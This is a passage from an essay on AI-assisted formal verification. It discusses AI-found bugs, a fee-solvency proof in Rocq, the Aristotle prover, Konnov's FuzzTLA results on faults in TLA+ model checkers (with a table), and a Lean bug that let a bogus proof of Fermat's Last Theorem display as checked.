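If the prompts were that short, Claude must have chosen many of the conditions itself, and at least some of them mattered. In Dan Luu's Zstd experiment, by contrast, agents with formal tools mostly proved irrelevant facts. But Luu used a different model, and Claude Opus 5.5 was working on existing code with real bugs, which may be easier than finding mistakes in code it has just written. We can't tell from the sixteen fixes how many bugs Claude missed, or how many of its theorems ruled out almost nothing.

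Some readers of Cherny's post concluded that anyone can now verify a program with a prompt, while others dismissed it as play-acting. Tolmach and Klaus don't accept such a run as proof that the code is correct, but they argue that describing code formally finds bugs because it forces people and models to spell out their assumptions. They also argue that the description stays useful afterwards as a reference for fuzzing and for testing later changes.

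In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, explains that its engineers chose to prove fee solvency, roughly the property that accounts can pay the fees for their transactions. They started from a written design, before any code existed. Within a few weeks, while modelling the design and proving the property in Rocq, they found the first bug, in a rule that checked only the sender's balance. They later proved that the C++ function that does these checks is equivalent to their model, so the result covers that function as well as the design.

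Fee solvency is much more like "no balance is negative" than "the program never crashes", because it depends on what the system is for. Someone had to realise that it was the property worth protecting. This is one company's account of its own work, but it suggests that the choice of property can matter more than who writes the proof.

There is less evidence about Harmonic, which sells an AI prover called Aristotle. Keles cites Harmonic's verification of C programs and hardware designs as a sign that companies that started with mathematics are now finding economic value in software. Engineers have also used Aristotle to help prove cryptographic code written in Rust correct. Conventional tools translate the Rust into Lean, and existing libraries define the mathematics that the code must match. Here too, the AI fills in the proofs for goals that people set.

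Keles is optimistic about formal verification but warns that people mean many different things by "formally verified". The term could apply to a libexpat that never crashes, a zlib that follows its standard, and an agent toolkit described in Lean. These are very different claims, and a customer needs to know which one a supplier is making. The "receipts" in PDD Kit would be a first step, because they separate what a proof covers from what only tests cover.

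### Who checks the checkers

All of these results depend on tools that could be wrong. In *Who checks the model checkers?*, Konnov (2026) looked for errors in the tools for TLA+. He had expected people to start generating verification tools with AI, and by December 2026 at least four new alternatives to the model checker TLC had appeared. A bug in an AI-written model checker may cause it to pass a system that breaks its invariants.

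Konnov built a fuzzer called FuzzTLA with support from the TLA+ Foundation. It generates random TLA+ models with conditions to check, and gives them to TLC and Apalache, an older alternative that uses a solver. If one tool reports that a condition holds and the other finds a violation, at least one of them is wrong.

Comparing two tools can't reveal a mistake that both make, so FuzzTLA has other tests. It rewrites a model in an equivalent form and checks that the verdict stays the same. It also builds models from random graphs with known structure, so it can predict which invariants should fail.

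FuzzTLA tried about 20 million models in more than 90 runs. Konnov lists 110 findings, of which 22 were incorrect verdicts.

| Tool | Findings | Incorrect verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Apalache | 57 | 17 |
| TLC | 26 | 4 |
| Manyan, a new model checker | 21 | 1 |
| Parser and shared modules | 6 | 0 |

Konnov ran only a few tests on Manyan, so the table doesn't show that it is more reliable than Apalache. TLC's four incorrect verdicts matter most for AI-written invariants, because *SysMoBench* and the etcd experiment both use TLC. Four faults are few for a tool that people have used for decades, and many of the faults appear only with formulas that nobody would write by hand. But Konnov points out that automatic translation could produce such formulas, and a language model might too.

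One error in Apalache concerned whole-number division. Dividing −7 by 2 gives −4 if the result is rounded down, or −3 if it is rounded towards zero. TLA+ tools are supposed to round down, but the part of Apalache that simplifies formulas rounded towards zero. Apalache could therefore give the wrong verdict on an invariant that depends on the result. People wrote that code, not an AI, but Konnov expects the same mistake wherever someone combines verification tools without checking that they agree on such details.

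Another error made Apalache treat a set as empty when it contained one element. As a result, it ignored some of the states in which a system could start, and would miss any violation that can be reached only from those states. In the accounts program, it might report that an invariant holds when it fails for a bank that opens with no accounts.

Konnov used Claude, Codex and Kimi to help sort the findings, so AI models helped test the tools that check AI-written code. He also mentions a proposal by George Pîrlea and Ilya Sergey to write new verification tools in Lean, as they did with their own tool, Veil. He finds their proposal hard to dispute in principle, but the new alternatives to TLC use languages such as C and Rust, and one runs on graphics processors, which Lean probably can't handle.

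Lean has had faults of its own. In September 2026, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* described a bug that made Lean display a bogus proof of the theorem as checked. Anthropic had announced a genuine proof in 13 million lines of Lean. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, and Lean's developers have fixed it in the next one. Readers would suspect a proof of a few lines, but nobody can inspect 13 million by eye, so the precautions in Lean's manual and a second, independent checker are most needed for long AI-written proofs.
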